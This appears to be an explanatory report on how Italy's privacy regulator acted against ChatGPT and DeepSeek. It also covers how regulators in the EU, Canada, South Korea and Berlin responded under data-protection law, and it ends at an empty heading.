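# How Italy's privacy regulator influenced action against AI developers in other countries

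## The Italian order against ChatGPT and the powers behind it

The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (Garante) is the independent public body that enforces privacy law in Italy. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI, the US company that develops ChatGPT, to stop handling the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI took the chatbot offline there and brought it back four weeks later, after making changes the Garante had asked for. Privacy regulators elsewhere in Europe, in Canada and in South Korea soon opened their own cases, and in January 2025 the Garante took action against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. The Garante had fined OpenAI €15 million in late 2024, but the Tribunale di Roma (2026), a court of first instance, annulled the fine because Ireland's data protection authority had taken charge by the time it was imposed.

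### Why a chatbot falls under privacy law

The order was based on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018. The GDPR covers almost anything a company does with personal data, from collecting it to deleting it. Personal data means any information about an identified or identifiable person, such as a name, an email address, or a sentence about a named person on a public web page.

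A chatbot developer handles personal data at two points. Users hand over account details and type things about themselves and others. Well before that, the developer trains the underlying model on huge amounts of text, much of it about people. OpenAI told the Garante that over 99% of the data for the first stage of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a large free archive of web pages. It added that it could not rule out personal information in advance, because the model needed it to learn how language works and to understand users' questions. Both statements are on record in the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that carried the fine. (The court annulled it without ruling on the substance, so the findings no longer stand, but it remains a detailed record of what the company and the regulator wrote to each other.)

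Training therefore affects people who have never opened ChatGPT, and under the GDPR a company needs a legal basis for every use of personal data, theirs included. Three such grounds matter here:

- consent;
- contract, which covers what a company must do with people's data to deliver a service they signed up for;
- legitimate interest, which a company can invoke if its reasons outweigh the interests of the people concerned, who then have a right to object.

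A developer cannot rely on contract to process data about people who have no agreement with it, and it cannot realistically get consent from everyone named on the web. That leaves legitimate interest as the legal basis for most training data, which is why so much of the Italian case concerned opt-outs.

### What the Garante could do, and why it could act alone

OpenAI had no office in the EU when it launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Article 3(2) of the GDPR also covers companies abroad, however, if they offer goods or services, free or paid, to people in the EU. OpenAI accepted that it came under the GDPR once Europeans began using ChatGPT, but argued that the regulation did not apply to its earlier work, including training done well before the launch, because it then offered nothing to anyone in the EU. The Garante replied that OpenAI needed a legal basis by launch day at the latest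 and could produce no document showing that it had chosen one by then. The Rome judge did not decide whether the GDPR applied to the earlier work. The question matters because, if OpenAI is right, a developer could train a model on Europeans' data and come under the law only on release.

Article 58(2) lists the corrective powers of every national authority. Under point (f), an authority may impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing". A temporary ban is an order to stop handling people's data while an investigation runs. For a chatbot, this comes close to a shutdown order, because the service cannot answer a question without processing what the user typed. Point (d) is the milder power to order a company to bring its processing into line with the regulation.

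Italian rules let the Garante act quickly in urgent cases because its president can issue an order alone. The order lapses unless the authority's panel ratifies it at its next meeting, within thirty days. A company that ignores the order risks an administrative fine and criminal penalties.

Normally, though, a national authority would not act alone on a service used across Europe. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop, a company with an establishment in the EU (a real and stable presence in a member state) answers in cross-border cases to the authority of the country where it has that establishment, or its main one if it has several. This lead authority takes the binding decisions and must involve the other authorities concerned. Those authorities can still handle cases that affect only their own country, adopt provisional measures when people's rights need urgent protection, and take up a case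 if the lead authority declines it.

A company with no EU establishment has no lead authority, so each national authority can act on its own territory. OpenAI was in that position in early 2023. It formed an Irish subsidiary on 24 March, six days before the Italian order, but Ireland's Data Protection Commission did not recognise that subsidiary as its EU establishment until 15 February 2024. Even the judge who annulled the fine accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened its formal sanctions procedure in January 2024, but the court found that it was wrong to keep the case after Ireland had stepped in.

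### The rehearsal: Replika

The Garante first used this method on generative AI two months before the ChatGPT order. On 2 February 2023 its president, Pasquale Stanzione, ordered the US company Luka to stop processing the data of users in Italy through Replika, a chatbot that plays a virtual friend, partner or mentor. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) shows that such an order needs little investigation. Stanzione relied on press reports of tests with the app, user reviews in which people complained of sexual content, and a check of the sign-up process, which required only a name, email address and gender. The chatbot carried on even when users said they were minors.

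Stanzione tied these child-safety worries to data protection through legal basis. Luka's privacy policy did not make clear which basis the company relied on, and it could not rely on a contract with children, because minors in Italy cannot validly enter into one of this sort. The case later led to a €5 million fine, which Luka contested in court, and to a new inquiry into how the company had trained its model, according to the Garante's *AI* press release.

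### The data breach and order no. 112

On 20 March 2023 a bug in an open-source software library showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI wrote in *March 20 ChatGPT outage* that the bug might also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour window. The details included names, email addresses and the last four digits of credit cards. OpenAI later counted 440 people in Italy among those potentially affected. It reported the breach to the Irish authority on 23 March, a day before it formed its Irish subsidiary, but did not notify the Garante. It said it had assumed in good faith that the Irish authority would pass the information on.

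News of the breach led the Garante to open an inquiry, but Stanzione did not mention the breach in the emergency order of 30 March. An unofficial English translation, the Garante's *Register of Measures No 112 of 30 March 2023* (2023), is little more than a page long and gives the findings in a handful of sentences. The Garante found that OpenAI gave no information to users or to the other people whose data it had collected, and that it had no appropriate legal basis for collecting personal data to train its algorithms. The Garante also found that OpenAI was processing inaccurate data, because ChatGPT's answers about people did not always match the facts, and that OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms limited the service to people aged 13 and over.

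This is thin evidence, and OpenAI later disputed much of it. The company said that a pop-up had warned users since the launch that trainers might read their conversations, and that its privacy policy had mentioned legitimate interests since 14 March. But the policy was available only in English and covered only data collected from users, not personal data taken from the web. Anyone who signed up could see that there was no age check. The Garante was able to issue an order within ten days of the breach because it could observe all of this without access to the model or OpenAI's records.

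The ban took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and the company had twenty days to report what it had done and to answer the alleged violations. OpenAI blocked access for users in Italy and told the Garante that it was willing to cooperate (Liguori and Foco, 2023, *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*). The block did not fully match the order, because Stanzione had banned the processing of data about everyone in Italy. Blocking Italian connections did not affect Italians' data already used to train the model, which kept running elsewhere.

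### Nine conditions for a return

OpenAI asked for a meeting on 3 April, and its senior managers met the Garante's panel by video two days later. In letters of 6 and 7 April, the company asked the Garante to lift the ban. On 11 April, three days after ratifying the ban, the panel agreed to suspend it conditionally in order no. 114, the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The order set nine conditions under the milder power of Article 58(2)(d). The ban would stop applying once OpenAI had met the first seven, which were due by 30 April. The investigation would continue regardless, and the Garante kept the right to step in again if the changes fell short.

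OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions, and reopened ChatGPT in Italy the same day. The Garante's 2024 decision contains the company's replies on all nine:

| Condition | What OpenAI did | Where the change applied |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Explain to users and non-users how training uses their data | Published a privacy policy and help pages on training | Europe, and partly beyond |
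| 2. Let non-users object to the use of their data for training | Added an online form for objection and erasure | Europe |
| 3. Let people correct false data about them, or have it erased if correction is impossible | Took requests by email or through the same form, and said it was still researching correction | Europe, through the form |
| 4. Show the privacy notice before sign-up | Put links on the home, log-in and registration pages; showed existing users a pop-up | Links on the general website; pop-up in Italy |
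| 5. Stop citing contract as the basis for training on users' data | Named legitimate interest | Wherever the GDPR applies |
| 6. Let users object to training on their own data | Offered an opt-out form | Beyond Italy |
| 7. Ask for users' ages | Asked new users for a date of birth and existing users for a declaration | Required for Italy |
| 8. Plan real age verification by 31 May, to start by 30 September | Hired Yoti, an outside age-checking company | Italy only |
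| 9. Run an information campaign agreed with the Garante by 15 May | Gave a newspaper interview, bought press notices and put up a web page | Italy |

Several of the first seven requirements were easy to meet. OpenAI chose legitimate interest over consent as its legal basis, so it could keep training on conversations unless users objected. *At the speed of AI* (2023), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, describes the new information page as open to both users and non-users, with a reminder that people in certain jurisdictions can object. Correcting inaccuracies was harder. OpenAI later told the Garante that it fixes them where it can, for instance by further training, and otherwise keeps the affected person's information out of the chatbot's answers altogether.

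OpenAI did less to restrict access by age than the Garante had asked. The Garante had ordered an age gate that would turn away everyone who declared an age under 18. OpenAI's gate turned away under-13s but admitted older minors if they confirmed that a parent had agreed, and ChatGPT still returned. OpenAI later began verifying ages through Yoti. Users could have their age estimated from a selfie, scan an identity document or use a credit card check, and Yoti passed only the result to OpenAI. The company maintained that neither Italian law nor the GDPR requires age verification, and that it was complying voluntarily.

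The information campaign went worst. OpenAI arranged an interview with Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, in the newspaper *La Repubblica*, and printed notices there and in *La Stampa*. Within days, the Garante objected that it had not agreed to any of this, and it later cited the campaign as one of the violations behind the fine. The campaign was due after ChatGPT had come back, when the Garante had much less leverage. It could have reimposed the ban, but an urgent ban over a publicity campaign would have been hard to justify.

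### What changed outside Italy

In order no. 114, the Garante required OpenAI to offer the objection and correction tools "at least" to people connecting from Italy, which left the company free to offer them more widely, as it did in Europe. Cyprus Mail's *ChatGPT is available again to users in Italy, spokesperson says* (2023) reports a company spokesperson's announcement of the objection form for users across the European Union. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) quotes a Garante statement that OpenAI had also given some of the new information to people outside Europe.

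The change that reached the most users is the hardest to credit to Italy. On 25 April, three days before ChatGPT returned to Italy, OpenAI began giving all users worldwide a setting to turn off their chat history, which also kept new conversations out of training. The timing suggests a link, but *New ways to manage your data in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's post announcing the setting, does not mention Italy and presents the setting as an easier version of an existing opt-out. OpenAI later told the Garante that users had been able to opt out through its support channels since the launch, and through an online form since February 2023. The Italian order may therefore have sped up or improved the worldwide opt-out, but it did not create it. The order's clearest effects are the European objection form and the age checks in Italy.

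### What another regulator could copy

Little of this depended on anything specific to Italy. The Garante used a privacy law already in force instead of waiting for legislation on AI. It issued an emergency order based on faults it could see from outside, before its investigation had established any violation. It then gave the company a list of conditions, with deadlines, for restoring the service. Other EU authorities had the same regulation and power to stop processing, even if their internal procedures were slower. But they had limited time to use that power, because from 15 February 2024 cross-border cases about ChatGPT belonged in principle to Ireland.

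## How other privacy regulators acted on ChatGPT, and what came of it

No other EU data protection authority followed Italy in banning ChatGPT, though any of them could have in spring 2023. Several began asking OpenAI questions instead, and together the authorities set up a taskforce. Canada opened an investigation that ended three years later with far more detailed findings than those in the Garante's emergency order. Italy's influence is well documented in some of these cases, but in others little besides the timing suggests it.

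### The first reactions in Europe

The French, German and Irish authorities asked the Garante for the reasons behind its order, but none of them copied it. Germany's federal data protection commissioner said a block was possible in principle, while Sweden's authority ruled one out.

Among the national inquiries, Spain's is the likeliest to have come from the Italian order. The Spanish authority first said that it had received no complaint about ChatGPT, then opened an inquiry in April 2023. The order and the attention it drew are the most plausible reason for the change, but this is an inference from the timing. France's authority, the CNIL, acted on complaints, which the GDPR would have required it to handle whatever Italy did. (The publicity may, of course, have encouraged people to complain.)

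In Germany, state authorities supervise most private companies, and several of these authorities sent OpenAI questionnaires that April. They asked where the training data came from, what legal basis OpenAI had for using it, how people could exercise their rights, and how the company protected minors. The Garante had raised most of these points a few weeks earlier. The overlap is only weak evidence that the Garante influenced the German authorities, because any authority applying the GDPR to a new chatbot would probably start with the same questions.

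### The ChatGPT taskforce

The clearest link to Italy is the taskforce created in April 2023 by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the EU's data protection authorities coordinate. Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024) traces it to concerns, led by the Garante, about ChatGPT. Members of the taskforce, which could not ban or fine anyone, exchanged information about their dealings with OpenAI, coordinated their public statements, and looked for issues on which they needed a common position. They also drew up a joint list of questions, according to The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT*. Because OpenAI had no lead authority, it might otherwise have faced conflicting demands from different countries.

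The taskforce published its preliminary views on 23 May 2024 in the European Data Protection Board's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce*. It did not settle whether legitimate interest could justify collecting training data from the web, because national investigations were still running. It suggested safeguards that would help a developer's case, such as leaving out certain sources and deleting or anonymising personal data before training. It also thought that OpenAI could not use its terms of service to make users responsible for complying with the GDPR.

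The taskforce was firmer on accuracy. It considered OpenAI's warnings about wrong answers useful but not enough to satisfy the GDPR's accuracy principle. Hummel, reporting for Reuters, quoted its concern that users would probably take what ChatGPT told them about people as fact, true or not. This supported one of the Garante's original objections, but the taskforce set no level of accuracy for chatbots to meet, and its views left each authority free to reach its own conclusions.

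### What happened to the European cases

By then Ireland had been OpenAI's lead authority for three months. Earlier national cases did not close automatically, and the Irish law firm William Fry noted that several were still open when the taskforce published its report. Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* also mentions investigations in Poland and Austria. But files moved to Ireland, and the Garante was the only EU authority to issue a final decision on the period around ChatGPT's launch. The Rome court has since annulled that decision.

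One Dutch complaint against OpenAI ended without a ruling. In June 2023 a person asked the company for a copy of all the personal data about them that it had used to train any model, and for its legal basis for using it. They were unhappy with the reply and complained on 4 October to the Dutch authority, which passed the complaint to Ireland's Data Protection Commission on 2 April 2024. The Commission first wrote to OpenAI about it nearly six months later.

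OpenAI then gave the complainant a copy of the data it held on them and some general information about training. It said it could search its training data for an identifier, such as an email address, but could not find everything about one individual because the data has no index of people. It had not found the complainant's email address in the training data, and it promised to filter their verified personal data out of future training. The complainant had written that they were still dissatisfied. The Irish authority later asked them to reply if they did not accept the outcome, received no answer, and treated the dispute as settled.

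The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (9 May 2025) closed the case almost two years after the original request. The complainant had received some data and a promise about future models. The record does not list the legal basis for training among the points OpenAI answered, and the authority made no finding on it. An amicable settlement may suit someone who only wants a copy of their data, but it leaves open whether the company was allowed to use that data.

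### Canada: from one complaint to four authorities

Canada's investigation began in April 2023, the month after the Italian order. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), it followed a complaint that OpenAI had collected, used and disclosed someone's personal information without consent. In May 2023 the federal office closed that complaint and opened a joint investigation with the privacy regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta, because of the technology's wider effect on privacy.

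The timing is consistent with Italian influence, but the four Canadian authorities did not mention it when they explained how their investigation began. When they found that OpenAI had collected significant amounts of personal information, they noted that some authorities elsewhere had found the same. The footnote to that remark, in the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), cites the EDPB taskforce's report rather than any decision by the Garante. It is therefore weak, indirect evidence that Italy influenced the Canadian findings.

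Unlike Italy's regulator, the Canadian authorities did not ban ChatGPT while they investigated. They took written submissions, interviewed OpenAI employees, some at the company's San Francisco headquarters, and tested ChatGPT in a laboratory between November 2023 and May 2024. They examined only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the case began. OpenAI refused to let them inspect its systems, citing security, confidentiality and operational reasons. So even after three years, the authorities relied heavily on the company's own account of how it had trained its models.

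### Why Canadian law applied

OpenAI argued that Canadian privacy law could not apply to anything it did before releasing ChatGPT, when it had no office or staff in Canada. It had made much the same argument to the Garante about the GDPR.

Canada's federal law applies to a foreign company if its activities have a "real and substantial connection" to the country, even if the company has no physical presence there. The authorities found such a connection because OpenAI offered ChatGPT in Canada, had paying subscribers there, applied its terms of service to Canadian users, and transferred personal information into and out of the country. It had also built its models partly with information about people in Canada or from Canadian sources.

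They used that last factor to answer OpenAI's argument about timing. They reasoned that training was inseparable from the commercial service it led to, and that OpenAI still held the data and was still using it to train models. Quebec's authority added that an invasion of privacy happens where the person concerned lives. If courts accept this reasoning, a developer cannot avoid Canadian law by finishing training before launching in Canada.

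Canada also has no equivalent of the one-stop-shop. OpenAI argued that the federal and British Columbian regulators could not both have jurisdiction, but the regulators replied that the two laws were designed to work together. Opening an office in one province would not have let the company choose its regulator.

### What the Canadian authorities found

The authorities published their findings on 6 May 2026. They accepted that developing ChatGPT was an appropriate purpose and that a model needs a large and varied body of text. They objected to how much personal information OpenAI had taken from the web and from licensed datasets. OpenAI had excluded some categories of website, such as those with pirated or adult content, but not social media or sites aimed at children. The authorities concluded that the training data must have included medical details, political opinions and information about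 children.

The authorities argued that OpenAI could have done this less intrusively, citing a tool it developed later that masks personal details before training. This is the weakest step in their reasoning, because the tool's existence does not prove that OpenAI could have built it at a comparable cost when it trained GPT-3.5. The authorities also acknowledged that the company may have faced technical hurdles.

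Their findings on consent were stronger. Federal law and the laws of British Columbia and Alberta require consent unless a specific exception applies, and legitimate interest is not a general alternative. OpenAI therefore argued that people had given implied consent by leaving information open on the web. It cited an Alberta court's view that people who post without privacy settings expect search engines to index what they write. The three authorities replied that search engines were familiar and led users to existing pages, whereas hardly anyone could have foreseen that an old forum post would help train a chatbot. Often someone else had posted the information. Some of it was also sensitive, and sensitive information generally requires express consent.

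The same three authorities found that OpenAI should have obtained express consent before training on users' conversations. Quebec's authority concluded that training on chats should be switched off by default. This goes further than the opt-out the Garante accepted in 2023.

The federal, British Columbian and Albertan authorities found that OpenAI had tested its models' accuracy on subjects such as maths and history but had never measured how often they were right about people. They also found that its warnings about errors were not prominent enough and that GPT-3.5 gave no sources users could check.

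All four authorities found that OpenAI did not give people adequate means to see, correct or delete their information. The company said it could not remove a person from a trained model, because the effect of each piece of training data is spread across billions of numerical settings. It could instead block the person's details from ChatGPT's answers and filter them out of future training, but it did so only when it could verify that the information belonged to the person asking. Someone with a common name and no matching email address or phone number might learn only that the name appeared somewhere in the data. The Dutch complainant had run into the same limit.

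OpenAI had also released the models without a finished policy on how long to keep personal information, and had no schedule for deleting the raw text it had taken from the web. The authorities treated these gaps, along with the missing accuracy tests, as a failure of accountability. They quoted an OpenAI cofounder's remark to the media that the company's biggest worry before the launch was the model's tendency to make things up. OpenAI had gone ahead because, in limited testing, the model seemed somewhat better than those already available.

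### OpenAI's response

OpenAI disagreed with the findings and maintained that it complied with Canadian law in most respects. It nevertheless said it had retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, and had used the new masking tool in training all the models that then powered ChatGPT. In the company's own tests, after some training on examples from the benchmark, the tool caught 98–99% of personal details and wrongly flagged 3–6% of other text. In its copy of the report, the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia also stated that the tool detected 25% more identifiers than the outside product OpenAI had previously used on conversations.

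This may be a bigger change than any the Italian order achieved, because it affects what goes into the models and so reaches people well beyond Canada. OpenAI built the tool during the investigation and presented it in reply to the preliminary findings, but OpenAI may have had other reasons to build it. The authorities did not themselves test the tool on OpenAI's systems.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) also lists what OpenAI promised to do next:

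- publish a blog post for Canadians about its privacy practices, at the same time as the report;
- warn people who use ChatGPT without logging in that it may train on their chats, and explain its data sources more fully, within three months;
- make exported data easier to read, and confirm safeguards for old datasets that it keeps, within six months;
- test a measure, also within six months, to stop ChatGPT giving the names or birth dates of public figures' underage relatives;
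- report to the authorities every quarter until it has done all of this.

These commitments are considerably milder than what the authorities had recommended. They leave out the recommendations that OpenAI stop collecting training data from sources with a lot of personal information, such as social media and discussion forums, and that it use personal information to train future models only with valid consent.

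### One investigation, different outcomes

The authorities agreed on most of the facts but applied four different laws. "Conditionally resolved" in the table means that an authority upheld the complaint but accepted the company's changes, provided the company keeps its promises.

| Authority | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Federal | Conditionally resolved | The masking tool, the retirement of the old models and OpenAI's other commitments reduce the risk enough |
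| British Columbia and Alberta | Unresolved | The models rely on scraped data for which OpenAI has not obtained consent and cannot obtain it |
| Quebec | Conditionally resolved on purposes, individual rights and accountability; unresolved on consent and retention; no finding on openness or accuracy | OpenAI did not show that people were properly informed or had consented where required, and did not tell users that it keeps old data for historical reference |

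The federal authority also took into account that the public now knows more about AI, so people can more reasonably expect companies to use their information for training. This reasoning is awkward because OpenAI's own product did much to make the practice familiar, so the company benefited from launching first and from the three years the investigation took.

In *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings*, written the day the report was published, Scassa (2026) argues that the federal authority stretched implied consent to serve the purpose that legitimate interest serves in Europe. She mainly blames the outdated law, and sees value in a negotiated solution that probably avoided litigation. Dufresne (2026), the federal commissioner, similarly called for updated privacy legislation when he presented the findings in *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of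 Canada regarding a joint investigation*.

The findings in British Columbia and Alberta are the most severe, since they imply that no model trained on personal information scraped in this way can comply with those provinces' consent rules. But they had little immediate effect. The three provincial authorities can issue binding orders, unlike the federal one, which can only make recommendations, but none of them did so in the report. The British Columbia and Alberta authorities joined in the recommendations and agreed to monitor OpenAI's progress. Quebec's authority said it would consider how the company carries out the recommendations before deciding whether to investigate further or issue orders.

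## DeepSeek: the Italian block and the responses of South Korea and others

OpenAI disputed much of the Garante's case but accepted that the GDPR applied once Europeans were using ChatGPT. The Chinese company DeepSeek did not accept that the GDPR applied to it. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek's R1 chatbot stunned investors in January 2025 by matching Western competitors at a fraction of the cost. Millions of people downloaded it within days. The Garante questioned the company on 28 January and two days later banned it from processing the data of people in Italy.

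### Two days from questions to order

The Garante had already received a complaint from Euroconsumers, a coalition of European consumer groups, according to Kowatek's *Italy sends first data watchdog request to DeepSeek* (2025). It then wrote to the two companies that run the chatbot, Hangzhou DeepSeek and Beijing DeepSeek. The Garante's press release *IA* lists the main questions: what personal data the companies collected, from which sources, for what purposes, on what legal basis, and whether they kept it on servers in China. The Record reported that the Garante also asked about web scraping and what DeepSeek told its users. Apart from the question about servers, the Garante had raised much the same issues in the ChatGPT case.

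DeepSeek had twenty days to answer the Garante but replied in one day. It said that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the order that followed, records the exchange.

The Garante confirmed that the app had gone from Apple's and Google's stores, but found that the website still worked and that people who had registered earlier could still log in. DeepSeek was restricting new registrations, but it blamed cyberattacks for that. The Garante concluded that DeepSeek "unquestionably" offered its service to people in Italy. That is a little too confident because, according to the GDPR's preamble, access to a website from the EU does not prove such an offer. The app's earlier presence in the Italian stores is probably better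 evidence.

The Garante found that DeepSeek had failed to cooperate, because its reply left the main questions unanswered. The privacy policy was only in English and did not give a legal basis for each use of data. DeepSeek also kept users' data in China without the safeguards the GDPR requires, and had not appointed a representative in the EU. (The order gives the date of the privacy policy as 5 December 2025, ten months in the future, which says something about how fast the Garante was working.)

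The Garante used the same legal power as it had against ChatGPT, but this time its full panel issued the order, declared the processing unlawful straight away and called the ban "definitive" instead of temporary. That word is misleading, because the Garante also opened an investigation and reserved the right to decide otherwise at the end of it. Unlike in April 2023, it set no conditions for the service's return, and there was little to negotiate with a company that denied being subject to the law. The Garante called DeepSeek's reply entirely insufficient in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the press release announcing the block.

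The block is most likely still in force, because in August 2026 the Garante's web page for the order did not link to any later decision lifting or replacing it. But the Garante addressed the order to two companies in China, not to Italian internet providers, so its effect on the website depends largely on whether DeepSeek complies.

### South Korea: a suspension by agreement

South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, wrote to DeepSeek on 31 January, the day after the Italian order, to ask how the company collected and processed personal information. The regulator also began its own tests of the service. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek App New Downloads Suspended* (2025) reports that these tests confirmed some shortcomings in the privacy policy and in the app's communication with third parties that Korean and foreign media had already pointed out. One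 of those third parties was ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

DeepSeek was far more accommodating to South Korea's privacy commission than to Italy's regulator. On 10 February it appointed a Korean law firm as its local agent. It admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law when it launched worldwide, and promised to cooperate. The commission expected the fixes to take a long time, so it advised DeepSeek to suspend the service first. DeepSeek agreed, and new downloads stopped at 6 p.m. on Saturday 15 February.

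People who already had the app could keep using it, and the web version stayed open to everyone. Nam Seok, who led the investigation, said the company could do little about installed copies and that blocking an internet service is not easy, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek App 'New Downloads' Suspended... Excessive Personal Data Collection Confirmed*. The commission asked users not to enter personal information until it had finished investigating.

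The commission then carried out a preliminary inspection, which checks services that pose a high privacy risk before a breach occurs. It published the results on 24 April, making South Korea the first country to release findings on DeepSeek, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). The main finding was that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to four companies in China and the United States without telling users or getting their consent. One of them, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud provider affiliated with ByteDance, had received the full text of users' prompts.

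DeepSeek replied that Volcano was legally separate from ByteDance and that it used the service to improve security and the app's interface. The commission answered that none of this required sending whole prompts. DeepSeek had fixed several of the problems by the time the findings came out:

| Problem | DeepSeek's response during the inspection | What the commission recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers abroad without notice or consent | Supplied documents on the transfers | Establish a legal basis for them |
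| Prompts sent to Volcano | Stopped sending them on 10 April | Delete the prompts already sent, immediately |
| Privacy policy only in Chinese and English, with required details missing | Submitted a revised policy on 28 March | Publish a policy in Korean |
| No way to refuse the use of prompts for training | Added an opt-out on 17 March | Follow the stronger safeguards the commission had urged on AI companies in 2024 |
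| No check for children under 14 | Added age verification | Find and delete any data collected from children |
| Security weaknesses | Fixed several | Improve security across all its systems |

The Express Tribune also gives 10 April as the date the prompt transfers ended, while Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data* gives 10 March. DeepSeek's old privacy policy mentioned collecting users' typing patterns and rhythms, but the company said it had written this before deciding what to collect and had never gathered such data.

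The first three recommendations in the table were "correction recommendations", which the commission issues for clear violations. The rest, including one to appoint a formal domestic representative, were "improvement recommendations", which it issues when a violation is less certain. Neither kind is binding at first. If DeepSeek accepted the correction recommendations within ten days, they would have the force of a formal corrective order. The company would then have to report on its progress within 60 days (Radio Free Asia, *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas*, 2025). The commission planned at least two follow-up checks.

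The app returned on 28 April, five days after the commission had adopted its findings. Nam had said DeepSeek could decide for itself when to resume. Its new policy had a section for Korea and named the four foreign recipients. Data could still go to China, but the policy said users could refuse the transfers. The commission had not yet confirmed that the old prompts were gone from Volcano's servers, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*.

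Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025. The underlying finding came out during a competition for the year's best examples of proactive administration, so it is weak evidence that Volcano deleted anything.

### Did South Korea follow Italy?

When Nam announced the suspension, he said the commission knew of no other country in which DeepSeek had suspended its service voluntarily, and that in Italy "the authorities blocked the service immediately after its launch" (The Korea Times, *Korean DeepSeek users' data sent to ByteDance*). The remark shows that the Korean officials knew of the Italian order and wanted to present their own approach as different, but it does not establish that the order prompted their inquiry.

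The one-day gap between the order and the Korean letter may reflect Italian influence, but the commission had its own reasons to look at DeepSeek. In 2024 it had spent about five months inspecting six AI services, including those of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and a popular new chatbot was an obvious next case. Italy may have influenced DeepSeek more than the commission, since a company just banned in one country has a reason to settle with the regulator in the next. This is a guess, and DeepSeek gave no such explanation.

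Nam's contrast is also weaker than it sounds, because DeepSeek withdrew its app before any binding order in both countries. It left the Italian stores before the Garante's ban, while arguing that it was not in the Italian market, and it withdrew in South Korea intending to return. "Voluntarily" overstates DeepSeek's initiative, since the commission had recommended the suspension.

DeepSeek made more changes in response to the Korean method. It stopped sending prompts to Volcano, added an opt-out and age checks, and told users where their data went. In Italy, the app was removed, but the company refused to discuss the rest. Timing may explain part of the difference, because the Garante acted 18 days before its own deadline for answers, while the Korean commission waited two weeks for an agent and a promise from the company. But DeepSeek had flatly denied in its first reply to Italy that the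 law applied, and the Garante had little reason to expect a better answer.

The weakness of the Korean approach was that DeepSeek had to agree to every step: the suspension, the recommendations and the deletion of the prompts. The Garante could act without DeepSeek's agreement, but it could not then make the company change how it handled data.

### The European taskforce widens its scope

The French, Belgian, Dutch and Luxembourg authorities also questioned DeepSeek about its use of personal data. Like OpenAI at ChatGPT's launch, DeepSeek had no lead authority, so each authority could act alone. In February 2025 an EDPB spokesperson said that several authorities had started actions and that more might follow, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

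The EDPB discussed DeepSeek at its meeting of 11 February. The minutes, *102nd Plenary meeting* (2025), describe only one national measure, the Italian order, although other authorities were also looking into the company. The members then agreed to extend the ChatGPT taskforce to all AI enforcement and to coordinate their work on DeepSeek there. Bertuzzi's *AI companies see EU data protection authorities set up AI enforcement task* (2025) also places the decision after Italy's urgent block. This is the best evidence that the Italian order influenced other regulators, though it led them to share information rather than issue their own bans.

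The members adopted the new mandate on 13 March. The EDPB's *103rd Plenary meeting* (2025) names the group the Generative AI enforcement Task Force and says it focuses on companies outside the one-stop-shop, whose cases nobody else coordinates. The EDPB also set up a quick response team for urgent matters, with up to two people from each authority, for a six-month trial. National authorities kept all their powers and did not have to pause a case to consult the team, so Italy could have issued the same order on the same day even if the team had already existed.

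### Berlin tries the app stores

DeepSeek had withdrawn its app only from the Italian stores, so Germans could still download it. On 6 May 2025 the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection asked the company to remove the app from the German stores, stop sending data to China, or meet the legal requirements for sending it. DeepSeek did none of these, and on 27 June the Commissioner announced that it had reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025).

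Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, had a narrower but better legal case than the Garante. Under Article 46 of the GDPR, a company that sends personal data to a country whose protections the EU has not recognised as adequate, such as China, must provide its own safeguards. Kamp found no convincing evidence that DeepSeek protected German users' data in China to the European standard, citing the Chinese authorities' extensive access to company data and the lack of legal remedies for users. She also had a stronger basis than the Garante for applying the GDPR, because DeepSeek offered the app with a German-language description and interface.

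Kamp used a new means of enforcement, Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It lets anyone notify a platform of illegal content, and the platform must then decide what to do about it. Kamp chose this route over a fine because she could not have enforced a fine in China, according to a Bloomberg story carried by The Edge Singapore. Apple and Google, by contrast, have companies in Ireland and a lot of business to lose in Europe.

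Apple and Google refused anyway. Such a notice informs a platform that a regulator considers an app illegal, but the platform does not have to agree. Had the companies complied, Berlin would have achieved roughly what DeepSeek did by itself in Italy in January. The authority's annual report, *Jahresbericht der Berliner Beauftragten für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit zum 31. Dezember 2025*, describes its plan to file an internal complaint with both companies and possibly proceed to dispute settlement.

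### Bans on government devices

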